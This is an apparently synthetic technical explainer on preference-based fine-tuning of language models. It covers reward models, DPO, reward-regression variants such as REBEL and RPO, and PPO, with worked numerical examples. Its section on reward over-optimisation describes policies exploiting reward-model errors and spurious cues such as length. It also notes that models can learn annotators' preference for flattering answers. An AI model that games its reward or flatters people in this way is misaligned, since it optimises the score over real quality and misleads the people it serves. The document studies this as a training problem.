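# Reward regression and on-policy reinforcement learning for aligning language models with preferences

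## Preference data, reward models and the objective both methods share

Reward regression and on-policy reinforcement learning are two ways of training a language model to give responses that people prefer. A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents. Developers usually then fine-tune it on written examples of good answers, and finally train it on judgements about which of two answers is better. This last stage is often called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although AI systems supply some of the judgements and some of the methods are not strictly reinforcement learning.

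Developers usually fit a reward model to the judgements, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. The reward model is a network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single number, higher for better responses. Reward regression treats the adjustment as a supervised learning problem. It computes the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt and changes the language model's probabilities until they reproduce that difference. The older approach is reinforcement learning in the style of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which the language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

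Researchers call the language model a policy and write it π. For a prompt x, the policy gives every possible response y a probability π(y | x), which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (the words and word fragments that the model outputs one at a time). Training should keep the policy close to a second, frozen model called the reference policy, π_ref, which is often the supervised fine-tuned model from which training starts.

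### Preference data

Each preference example consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the better one. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that learning from preferences works in large part because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. Annotators often mark their choice on a graded scale, such as a five-point scale from "A much better" through "tie" to "B much better". Reward-model training commonly discards the grades and keeps only which response won.

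The winning response may still be a bad one. For example, both answers to a mathematics question may be wrong, with one preferred because it is less wrong or clearer. Labels are also noisy. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) asked people to compare summaries of Reddit posts. When the summaries came from two well-trained models, raters agreed with each other 65% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. When one summary came from a sampling setting that made the output much worse, agreement rose to 87%. Annotators also tend to favour long answers and answers that flatter them, and a model can learn these biases from the data.

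### From comparisons to scores

To turn comparisons into scores, most work relies on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Suppose each response has a hidden score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model then gives the probability that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. Reward scores therefore have no natural zero, which will be useful below.

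Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters so that the observed labels become as probable as possible. With y_w for the winner and y_l for the loser, the loss on one pair is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

and training minimises its average over the dataset. This is ordinary logistic regression on score differences. If the model puts the winner two points ahead, the loss is about 0.13; if it puts the loser two points ahead, the loss is about 2.13, and the gradient widens the gap in the right direction. The network itself is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer on top that outputs one number.

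This formula fits human preferences only loosely. *Lecture 8*, a set of slides accompanying Lambert's book, notes that preferences drift during labelling, depend on framing, can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) and have many dimensions, which the score reduces to one. The Bradley-Terry model also raises a statistical concern, because it comes from game matching, whereas most responses in a preference dataset are compared with very few others. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) examine why the model should work with such sparse comparisons and derive a convergence rate for reward models of this kind.

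### The objective

Given a reward model r, both families of methods aim at the same target. They look for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E is the average over prompts from a dataset and responses from the policy π. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average over the policy's own responses of

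log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ).

The KL divergence between π and the reference policy is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses to which the reference policy assigns low probability. The log-ratio of the two policies' probabilities for a single response is easy to compute, since both models output token probabilities. The usual PPO set-up subtracts β times this log-ratio from the reward.

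The constant β controls how heavily the objective penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference. A very large β keeps the policy almost identical to the reference, and as β approaches zero the policy puts all its probability on whichever response the reward model scores highest. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near responses like those in the reward model's training data, the only ones it scores accurately, and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. Lambert reports that many developers turn the penalty off when they train models for reasoning with automatic checks of correctness as the reward.

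### The best policy, and why nobody can compute it

This objective has an exact solution. Fix one prompt. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average, over responses from π, of

log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) − r(x, y)/β.

Since r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), it can move inside the first logarithm, which becomes

log( π(y | x) / [π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)] ).

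The quantity in square brackets is almost a policy, except that it does not sum to one. Call its sum over all responses Z(x) and divide by it:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The expression to minimise is now KL(π ‖ π_opt) − log Z(x). Because log Z(x) does not depend on π, we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π_opt.

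For example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the optimal probabilities are 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Halving β to 0.5 shifts more probability to the highest-reward response, giving 0.04, 0.16 and 0.80. The optimal policy reweights the reference policy's probabilities, so a response with zero reference probability stays at zero whatever its reward.

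With three responses, Z(x) is a sum of three terms, but for text it is a sum over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences of 100 tokens, and each prompt needs its own sum. Averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference policy gives an estimate of Z(x) in principle, but rare responses with very high rewards can dominate the average, so a stable estimate takes a great many samples. Even if Z(x) were known, generating a response from π_opt token by token would require a similar sum after every partial response. The formula defines π_opt exactly but doesn't provide a way to train a neural network to match it.

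### The implicit reward and DPO

The way round Z(x) is to run the formula backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log( π_opt(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β · log Z(x).

The sum Z still appears, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when we take the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. In the toy case with β = 1, the log-ratios are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the rewards 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by log Z, so the gaps between them are unchanged.

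The quantity β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) is defined for any policy π, optimal or not, and is called the implicit reward. A policy is the optimal policy for r if, for every pair of responses, the difference in its implicit reward equals the difference in r. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that, under mild assumptions, every reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model equals some policy's implicit reward plus a term that depends only on the prompt, so restricting rewards to this form loses no generality.

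So training a policy can look just like fitting a reward model. One option is to take score differences from an actual reward model and fit the implicit reward to them with a squared loss, which is reward regression. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method in the 2023 paper, skips the reward model. It puts the implicit reward straight into the logistic loss from the Bradley-Terry fit:

−log σ( β · log[π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β · log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

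Each update raises the probability of the winner relative to the loser, with more weight on pairs that the implicit reward currently ranks badly. At the start, the policy equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and every pair gets a weight of one half. Pairs that the implicit reward later ranks correctly by a wide margin get almost no weight. Training requires no sampling and no second network to supply scores.

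*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) writes the losses of DPO and related methods as a convex function of the difference in implicit rewards. DPO uses the logistic function, and its variant IPO penalises the squared distance between that difference and a fixed margin. Neither method has information on how much better the preferred response was, whereas a reward model supplies a separate margin for every pair. Because it is trained only on preference labels, DPO can also drift to degenerate solutions that put nearly all probability on responses absent from the data.

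### Reward over-optimisation

The derivation treats r as given, but people care about the quality that r is meant to measure. Reward over-optimisation occurs when the score on the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and optimised policies against those smaller models. As the policies moved away from their starting point, the gold score rose and later declined. Adding a KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the start. It had an effect similar to stopping optimisation earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their settings.

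One common explanation is that the policy produces responses during training that are unlike any in the reward model's training data, and the reward model scores some of them too high. Another is that the reward model may have learned a spurious cue, such as length, that correlates with quality in its training data but stops doing so as the policy is optimized against the reward model.

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found much the same curve. They trained models with DPO and two related methods on Reddit summarisation, using seven values of β and GPT-4 as the judge. Win rates rose and then fell as the allowed divergence grew, and the runs with the loosest constraint peaked after about a quarter of one pass through the data.

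How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data there is. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that, in a simplified model, the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of the KL divergence allowed and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their experiments, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this form closely. Because of the logarithm, ten times as many comparisons justify only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

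### Where the responses come from

Besides the loss, a training method must specify which responses to compute it on. Offline training uses responses collected before training starts, which may come from the reference policy, other models or people. On-policy training uses responses the current policy has just generated. Practitioners also use "on-policy" more loosely. Lambert notes that for preference data it often means only that the responses came from the same family of models. The strict sense matters here because a dataset sampled from the starting model becomes less like the policy's own output as training changes the policy.

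Offline training takes less compute. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) compute all reward scores once, ahead of time and in parallel, and then train almost exactly as DPO does. On-policy training is slower because it has to generate text throughout. It also needs a judgment of each new response, which a reward model can provide immediately but a fixed set of human labels cannot, so DPO in its basic form is an offline method.

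| | Fixed dataset (offline) | Fresh samples (on-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised loss on log-probability ratios | DPO, from preference labels; reward distillation, from reward-model scores | REBEL, from reward-model scores |
| Policy gradient | none of these four | PPO, from reward-model scores |

*REBEL* (Gao, Chang and colleagues, 2024) can combine on-policy and offline data. It draws one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from either the current policy or a fixed dataset. (The paper's 1/η is β, and its reference policy is the latest policy.) One cell is empty because a policy gradient is an average over the policy's own responses, so using another policy's responses means reweighting each one by a ratio of probabilities. PPO does this for responses that are a few updates old, but the ratios become extreme once the two policies differ a lot.

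DPO and PPO differ in their loss, and PPO also uses fresh samples and a separate reward model, which DPO does not. If PPO outperforms DPO in an experiment, any of these differences could be the cause.

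## How regression trains a policy to match reward differences

Reward regression builds on the fact that the optimal policy's implicit reward equals the reward r apart from β · log Z(x), which cancels between two responses to the same prompt. For any pair y₁ and y₂, subtraction therefore leaves

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · log( π_opt(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x) ) − β · log( π_opt(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x) ).

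The left side takes two calls to the reward model, and the right side takes only token probabilities. For a policy that is not yet optimal the two sides disagree, and training minimises the square of the disagreement:

L = ( β · log[π(y₁ | x) / π_ref(y₁ | x)] − β · log[π(y₂ | x) / π_ref(y₂ | x)] − [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] )².

This is the pairwise squared loss, averaged over many prompts and pairs. Three groups arrived at it around the same time in 2024, and most of the methods below are variations on it. Swapping y₁ and y₂ flips the sign of the expression inside the square but leaves the loss unchanged, so the pairs don't need preference labels. The reward can come from any function that returns a number, not just a Bradley-Terry model.

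The gradient of the loss is

2β · (implicit-reward gap − reward gap) · (∇log π(y₁ | x) − ∇log π(y₂ | x)).

When the implicit-reward gap is too small, a training step makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂. When the gap is too large, the step makes y₁ less likely relative to y₂. DPO's loss instead keeps falling, ever more slowly, as the gap in favor of the preferred response grows.

### A worked example

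Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C, and set β = 1.

| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Reference × exp(reward) | Optimal probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 1.359 | 0.433 | −0.143 |
| B | 0.3 | 0 | 0.300 | 0.096 | −1.143 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 1.478 | 0.471 | 0.857 |

The fourth column sums to Z = 3.137, whose logarithm is 1.143. Dividing the column by Z gives the optimal probabilities. A's log-ratio is 1 higher than B's, and C's is 1 higher than A's and 2 higher than B's. These gaps equal the reward differences. Each log-ratio is the corresponding reward minus 1.143.

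At the start of training, the policy equals the reference, so every log-ratio is zero and the losses on the three pairs are 1, 1 and 4. At the optimum, all three losses are zero, and reaching it doesn't require the value 1.143.

Each pair constrains only the difference between two responses' log-ratios. Suppose the dataset contains A and B but never C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.09, 0.02 and 0.89 fits the data almost perfectly, because A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1. The loss would be just as low if C were gibberish. This is why the guarantee that minimising the loss gives the optimal policy assumes data covering every possible response.

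### Fixed pairs, scored once

Reward distillation applies the loss to a dataset that exists before training starts. Fisch and colleagues compute the scores in advance and suggest reusing the preference pairs used to train the reward model. Since the loss doesn't use labels, a developer can also add any number of unlabelled pairs. The reward model can be much larger than the policy, which isn't possible in DPO because the policy itself serves as the reward model.

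The policy will copy the reward model's mistakes, so Fisch and colleagues also propose a pessimistic version. It adds a penalty on KL(π_ref ‖ π), the divergence averaged over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. Apart from a constant, this penalty is the ordinary supervised loss on text the reference policy would write, so it stops the policy from abandoning such text. Another variant uses several reward models. For each small batch, it computes the distillation loss against each model and trains on the smallest loss. In one experiment, they built five reward models from subsets of the data in which the longer summary won 20%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 80% of the time, so the models differed in how much they rewarded length.

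Value-based calibration also trains on a fixed set of responses, but generates them specifically for this training. In *Don't Forget Your Reward Values*, Mao, Li and colleagues (2024) motivate the method by criticizing DPO and similar methods for learning only from the order of responses. If two answers have nearly equal rewards and a third is far better, a ranking treats the large and small gaps alike, whereas fitting the reward gaps accounts for their sizes.

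In their procedure, the supervised fine-tuned model writes n responses to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The training loss differs from plain distillation in two ways. First, it divides each reward gap by the standard deviation of the scores for that prompt. In the example, the standard deviation of 1, 0 and 2 is 0.82, so gaps of 1 and 2 become 1.22 and 2.45. Multiplying every score for a prompt by ten would leave these scaled gaps unchanged. The division amounts to a stronger KL penalty on prompts with widely spread scores, and it keeps those prompts from dominating training.

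Second, the method uses all pairs among the n responses and gives more weight to the worst-fitted ones. For each prompt, it combines the pairs' losses as λ · log Σ exp(loss/λ). Mao and colleagues set λ to 0.2, so a pair whose loss is 0.2 higher than another's gets about 2.7 times the weight. They reason that when n is large, most pairs are easy and would dominate a plain average.

### Fresh pairs and a moving reference

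REBEL uses the same squared loss but changes the data and the reference policy as it goes. Each round has four steps:

1. Take a batch of prompts and have the current policy, π_t, write a response to each.
2. Get a second response to each prompt, either from π_t again or from a fixed dataset.
3. Score both responses with the reward model.
4. Minimise the pairwise squared loss with π_t as the reference policy. The result is π_(t+1), which writes the responses in the next round and serves as its reference.

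Gao and colleagues drew both responses from the current policy in most of their experiments. For summarisation, they used batches of 512 prompts and made four passes over each batch before generating the next.

Step 4 resets the reference, which changes what β means. In reward distillation, β limits the policy's total distance from the starting model, while in REBEL it limits only how far the policy moves in one round. If every round fits the rewards exactly, each one multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. After two rounds, the example's probabilities are 0.248, 0.020 and 0.732, the same as after one round with β = 0.5. After enough rounds, nearly all the probability is on C.

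To stop this drift, Gao and colleagues put a second penalty inside the reward. For summarisation, the regression target was the reward model's score minus 0.05 times log(π_t/π_0), where π_0 is the initial model. One can show algebraically that, with β = 1 per round and exact fits, each round closes a twentieth of the remaining distance, measured in log-ratios, to the policy that is optimal for the original objective with β = 0.05. In this set-up, the inner penalty therefore determines which policy training converges to, while the outer penalty affects how quickly it converges.

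One of the chat experiments used much larger rounds. The policy wrote five responses to every prompt in the dataset, and training paired the best-scoring with the worst-scoring, which widens the reward gaps. In the first round, β was one millionth and there was no inner penalty. With that β, the regression target for a reward gap of 0.01 is a log-ratio gap of 10,000, which a single pass over the data can't plausibly produce. The loss in that round probably mostly set the direction of each update, while the learning rate and the number of steps determined how far the policy moved. A small β in a published configuration is therefore not evidence that the policy came close to the optimum for that β.

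REBEL can also work without scalar rewards, which helps when preferences are circular. A preference model then estimates how likely one response is to be preferred to another. Gao and colleagues replace r(x, y) with a measure of how often y is preferred to other responses from the current policy. This reward changes every round because the policy generating those other responses changes.

### Subtracting the mean reward

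Regression can use one response at a time if another quantity replaces log Z(x). In an early step in this direction, *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (Zhu, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed a squared-error loss based on estimated advantages as an alternative to PPO. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the average reward the current policy earns on that prompt.

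The Kimi method, named after the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models of the Chinese company Moonshot AI, works in a similar way. For each prompt the current policy π_t writes several responses, and the loss on each is

( β · log[π(y | x) / π_t(y | x)] − [r(x, y) − mean reward] )².

An exact version would subtract β · log Z(x) instead of the mean reward. In the example, the mean reward under the reference policy is 0.9, while log Z is 1.143. The targets for the three log-ratios are therefore 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1, each 0.243 too high. No policy can meet all three, because its probabilities would sum to 1.275. *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the policy that minimizes the loss. Its formula gives probabilities of 0.469, 0.114 and 0.417 here, so the policy moves in the right direction but less far than the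 exact optimum of 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471.

The error depends on β. At β = 10, the mean of 0.9 is close to the exact value of 0.925. At β = 0.1, the mean is still 0.9, but the exact value is 1.839.

The Kimi loss is more cautious than the pairwise loss because it subtracts the average only from the rewards, while the pairwise loss in effect subtracts it from both the rewards and the implicit rewards. Averaged over fresh responses to one prompt, the Kimi loss equals half the pairwise loss plus the square of β · KL(π_t ‖ π), which penalises any movement away from π_t. Xu and colleagues describe the same effect in another way, proving that the method solves the usual problem with a second penalty on the χ² divergence, which is the average squared relative change in each response's probability. The strength of this penalty adapts to the rewards, and it holds the policy back most when the average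 reward is low.

That matters a lot for hard problems with a right-or-wrong reward. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time and β = 0.1. In one round, the exact update would cut the probability of a wrong answer from 90% to 0.04%, while the mean-reward version would cut it to about 25%.

Using the mean moves the policy less far, but the exact target is hard to estimate from a few samples. Consider a wrong response to the same problem, with seven other sampled responses used to estimate its baseline. If none of the seven is correct, the target log-ratio is 0 under either method. If one is correct, the target drops to −8.1 with the estimated normaliser and to −1.4 with the mean. The target is therefore much more sensitive to a single lucky sample when it relies on the estimated normaliser. The pairwise loss avoids this estimate because its target is the difference between two known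 scores.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) finds the mean baseline in both Kimi models and in some versions of two more recent methods, OAPL and KARL. It treats the gap between the mean and the normaliser as a bias and concludes that the method needs stronger regularisation to control this bias. But under the paper's assumptions, the mean baseline also makes the loss convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

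### Replacing the square

Reward-aware Preference Optimization (RPO), a family of losses from the chip company NVIDIA, compares the same two gaps as reward distillation but lets the user choose how to measure the distance between them. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study two choices in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*. Using the squared distance gives reward distillation. The other choice converts each gap into a probability with the function σ and takes the KL divergence between the two probabilities. For C against A, the reward gap of 1 becomes a target probability of 0.731. The policy's gap starts at zero, which becomes a probability of 0.5, so the initial loss is 0.11.

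Both losses are zero when the gaps are equal, but they differ in how they treat large gaps. Early in training, a pair with a reward gap of 10 has a squared loss of 100, a hundred times that of a pair with a gap of 1. Under the KL version, its loss is 0.69, only about six times that of the pair with a gap of 1. A few extreme scores from the reward model can therefore dominate a batch under the squared loss, but not under the KL version.

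DPO and its variant IPO are special cases that set the target gap between the preferred and rejected responses without a reward model. With an infinite target gap, the target probability is 1 and the KL divergence reduces to the DPO loss. IPO uses the squared distance with a fixed, finite target gap.

| Method | Distance | Target for the winner's lead over the loser |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL | infinite |
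| DPO with a known rate of correct labels, c | KL | log(c / (1 − c)), or 2.2 if c = 0.9 |
| IPO | squared | 1/2 for every pair |
| Reward distillation | squared | the reward model's score difference |

Fisch and colleagues derive IPO by giving the winner a reward of 1 and the loser a reward of 0, which makes the target 1 instead of 1/2. The two versions are equivalent because doubling the target has the same effect as halving β.

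RPO also multiplies the reward gap by a constant before the comparison. With the squared loss, this constant is redundant because raising it has the same effect as lowering β. With the KL version, the constant has its own effect. A large value pushes the target probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes the loss resemble DPO with labels from the reward model. Sun and colleagues tried constants between 1 and 100 in their runs on fixed datasets.

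The family extends to K responses per prompt. The squared version first subtracts from each response's reward the average reward of the other K − 1 responses, for both implicit and explicit rewards. For example, rewards of 1, 0 and 2 become 0, −1.5 and 1.5. The subtraction removes Z(x), which would stay in the loss if the error on each response were squared directly. On fresh samples, this version has the same gradient as RLOO, a policy-gradient method.

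The KL version applies a softmax, which exponentiates the K values and divides each result by the sum of the results. The rewards in the example become 0.245, 0.090 and 0.665, and the implicit rewards at the start become one third each. The coefficient on each response's log-probability is its softmax reward minus its softmax implicit reward, so the first update pushes C up with strength 0.33 and B and A down with strengths 0.24 and 0.09. The softmax targets aren't the optimal probabilities because they leave out the reference policy, which the implicit rewards take into account.

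The choice of distance is independent of the choice of data, and Sun and colleagues give pseudocode for four combinations. Offline RPO uses a dataset that already includes scores. Online RPO samples new responses at every step but, unlike REBEL, keeps its reference policy fixed. The two iterative versions run one of these methods for a while, reset the reference to the latest policy, and start again. The offline iterative version also uses new responses each time it restarts.

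### Weighted fine-tuning is a different method

Some methods with "regression" in their names don't fit reward differences. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) samples several responses per prompt from the current policy, then does supervised fine-tuning on all of them, with each response's loss multiplied by a weight. The name comes from advantage-weighted regression, a 2019 method in which the weight is exp(advantage/β). *Direct Advantage Regression* multiplies this weight by a power of π_ref(y | x)/π_t(y | x), which reduces the weight of responses that are more likely under the current policy than under the original reference. It also normalises the advantages across the batch and caps the combined weight, because exponentials can become very large.

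With unlimited samples, the basic weighted method and reward regression have the same target policy. In the example, the weights for A, B and C are 1.105, 0.407 and 3.004. Multiplying the reference probabilities by these weights and rescaling gives 0.433, 0.096 and 0.471 again.

With few samples, weighted fine-tuning and reward regression can give different results. Suppose the policy samples A once, B once and never C. Every weight is positive, so weighted fine-tuning pushes up the probability of both A and B. Its loss is lowest when A has probability 0.731, B has 0.269 and C has zero, even though C is the best response. The pairwise squared loss is lowest whenever A's log-ratio exceeds B's by 1, whatever the probability of C. Reward regression can also lower the probability of a bad response directly, whereas in weighted fine-tuning a bad response loses probability only because others gain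 more.

### What each variant generates, stores and scores

| Variant | Responses to generate | Scores from the reward model | Probabilities under other policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward distillation | None, if preference pairs exist | Once per response, before training; five times with five reward models | Reference, computed once and saved |
| Value-based calibration | n per prompt, once, from the fine-tuned model | Once per response, before training | Reference, computed once and saved |
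| REBEL | Two per prompt each round, or one if a dataset supplies the other | Every new response | Latest policy, saved before the update; initial model too, if the reward includes a penalty |
| Kimi method | Several per prompt each round | Every new response, then averaged by prompt | Latest policy, saved before the update |
| Offline RPO | None, if a dataset with two or more responses per prompt exists | Once per response, before training | Reference, computed once and saved |
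| Online RPO | Two or more per prompt at each step | Every new response | Reference, computed for every new response |
| Direct Advantage Regression | Several per prompt each round | Every new response, then averaged by prompt | Latest policy and fixed reference |

Methods that train on fixed data can save one reward and one reference probability per response, then remove the reward model and the reference policy from memory before training begins. Online RPO and REBEL with its inner penalty have to keep a frozen model in memory to compute the probability of each new response. None of these methods trains a value network, the extra model that PPO uses to predict rewards.

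Generating responses usually takes more computation than scoring them, because a model writes a response one token at a time, while a reward model scores the finished text in a single pass. Mao and colleagues chose fixed responses because they lacked the computing power for on-policy sampling, and because generation is easier to speed up when the model's parameters stay the same. Iterative offline RPO is a compromise that generates a whole dataset in parallel, trains on it, and repeats, typically fewer than ten times.

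## How PPO-style reinforcement learning uses the same reward

Reward regression gives every pair of responses a target gap and stops pushing once the policy reaches it. PPO-style reinforcement learning has no such target, and each response's score determines how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability. PPO is the most elaborate method in the family. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later applied it to language models.

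### The policy gradient

Let R(x, y) be the reward after the KL penalty, r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). The objective J is the average of R over the policy's own responses. Its gradient, the direction in which a small change to the network's parameters raises J fastest, is

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇log π(y | x) ].

The term ∇log π(y | x) is the direction of parameter change that makes response y more likely, and E averages over prompts and over responses sampled from π. The formula follows from the rule that the derivative of a probability equals the probability times the derivative of its logarithm. For one prompt, J is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all responses. Applying the rule turns the derivative of that sum into another average over the policy's responses, which a batch of samples can estimate. The calculation doesn't differentiate the reward model, so a program that checks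 answers can replace it.

Because probabilities always sum to one, ∇log π averages to zero over the policy's responses. R depends on the policy through the penalty, which adds a term to the gradient, but this term therefore averages to zero. For the same reason, subtracting from the reward any number that depends only on the prompt, known as a baseline, does not change the average gradient.

A good baseline makes the estimate much less noisy. In the three-response example, A, B and C have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 1, 0 and 2, so the mean reward is 0.9. If the raw rewards are the weights, a batch containing only A pushes A up with a weight of 1, although A is barely better than average. Subtracting the mean gives advantages of 0.1, −0.9 and 1.1, so the same batch pushes A up with a weight of only 0.1.

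These are the advantages at the start, when the policy equals the reference and the penalty is zero. The penalty grows as the policy moves away from the reference. At the optimum for β = 1, the reward minus the log-ratio is the same for every response, so all three advantages and the gradient are zero.

### One training round

Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's 2020 work on summarising Reddit posts and published their settings. One round of their PPO training goes like this:

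1. The policy writes a summary of up to 53 tokens for each of 512 posts.
2. The reward model scores each finished summary. A summary without an end-of-text token gets −1 instead, because the reward model learned to give scores only at that token.
3. A KL penalty reduces or raises the reward of each token.
4. A value network estimates how much each token helped, which gives an advantage per token.
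5. The optimiser takes four gradient steps on the batch, using the clipped objective described below. Training then discards the batch and returns to step 1.

A full run covers a million summaries, or about 1,950 rounds.

In step 3, the penalty on token y_t is β · log(π(y_t | s_t)/π_ref(y_t | s_t)), where s_t is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Huang and colleagues set β to 0.05, so the penalty is 0.035 for a token twice as likely under the policy as under the reference. If a token is less likely under the policy, the penalty is negative and slightly increases the reward. The last token also receives the reward model's score, and the rewards of all the tokens add up to R(x, y). Most of the reward therefore comes at the last token, and the method has to estimate which earlier tokens contributed to it.

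### Credit for single tokens

The value network takes a prompt and a partial response and predicts V(s_t), the total reward still to come. In Huang and colleagues' set-up, it starts as a copy of the reward model. It then trains alongside the policy, minimizing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed.

Suppose response C consists of three tokens and ignore the KL penalty. Before the first token, the value network predicts 0.9, the average for the prompt. After the first token it predicts 0.8, and after the second 1.9. The final score is 2. The prediction error for each token is

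δ_t = R_t + V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t),

where R_t is the token's own reward and the value after the last token is zero. The errors are −0.1, 1.1 and 0.1. They add up to 1.1, C's advantage as a whole, and nearly all of it comes from the second token.

These errors are only as good as the value network. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) hedges against its mistakes by adding later errors to each token's own, with weights that shrink by a factor λ per token:

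Â_t = δ_t + λ · δ_(t+1) + λ² · δ_(t+2) + …

(The general formula also discounts later rewards, but work on language models almost always turns this off, since the score belongs to the whole response.)

| Token | Prediction before it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 0.95 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | −0.1 | 1.035 | 1.1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.195 | 1.2 |
| Third | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

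With λ = 0, each token's advantage depends only on how the value network's prediction changed at that token. This assigns credit precisely and with little noise, but any error in the value network directly biases the update. With λ = 1, the advantage is the reward that followed minus the prediction at that point. The value network is then only a baseline and can't bias the gradient, but the first token's advantage includes the noise from sampling every later token.

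Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tried 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 when training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on dialogue. The reward was highest at λ = 1 and fell with each reduction in λ. In that setting, at least, the value network's errors did more harm than the noise it was supposed to remove.

### The clipped objective

After the first gradient step, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. PPO corrects for this with the ratio

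ρ_t = π(y_t | s_t) / π_old(y_t | s_t),

where π_old is the policy that generated the batch. Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, warns against confusing π_old with the reference policy: π_old changes every round and appears in this ratio, while the reference stays frozen and appears in the KL penalty. PPO then maximises

L = E[ min( ρ_t · Â_t, clip(ρ_t, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Â_t ) ].

Here E is the average over all tokens in the batch, Â_t is the advantage computed before the first step, and ε is the clip range, usually 0.2. The clip function returns ρ_t if ρ_t is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the nearer limit otherwise. At the first step every ratio is 1, so clipping has no effect and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

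A token's gradient vanishes in two cases: when its advantage is positive and its ratio is above 1.2, and when its advantage is negative and its ratio is below 0.8. In both cases the token's probability has already moved far enough in the intended direction. The minimum keeps the gradient for tokens whose probability has moved the wrong way. If a token with a positive advantage has a ratio of 0.7, the clipped term is flat, but the unclipped term is smaller, so the minimum selects it and the gradient still raises the token's probability. Wang, He and colleagues (2019) found in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* that the method performed extremely badly without the minimum.

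Suppose A, B and C in the example are one-token responses. C starts at 0.2 with an advantage of 1.1. Once its probability passes 0.24, its own samples stop pushing it up in that round, although the KL optimum is 0.471. B's samples stop pushing its probability down once it falls below 0.24, and A's stop pushing its probability up once it passes 0.6. If every round raised C's probability by the 20% limit, C would need five rounds to pass 0.471. The clip range thus limits how fast the policy changes, while β and the reference policy determine where training should end.

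### Why clipping does not bound the distance between policies

Clipping the ratio is meant to bound how far the policy can drift from the version that generated the data, but the objective doesn't guarantee this. Clipping removes an incentive to move further without penalising a policy that has already moved too far. Lambert writes in his book that clipping bounds the drift, which is a fair description of the aim.

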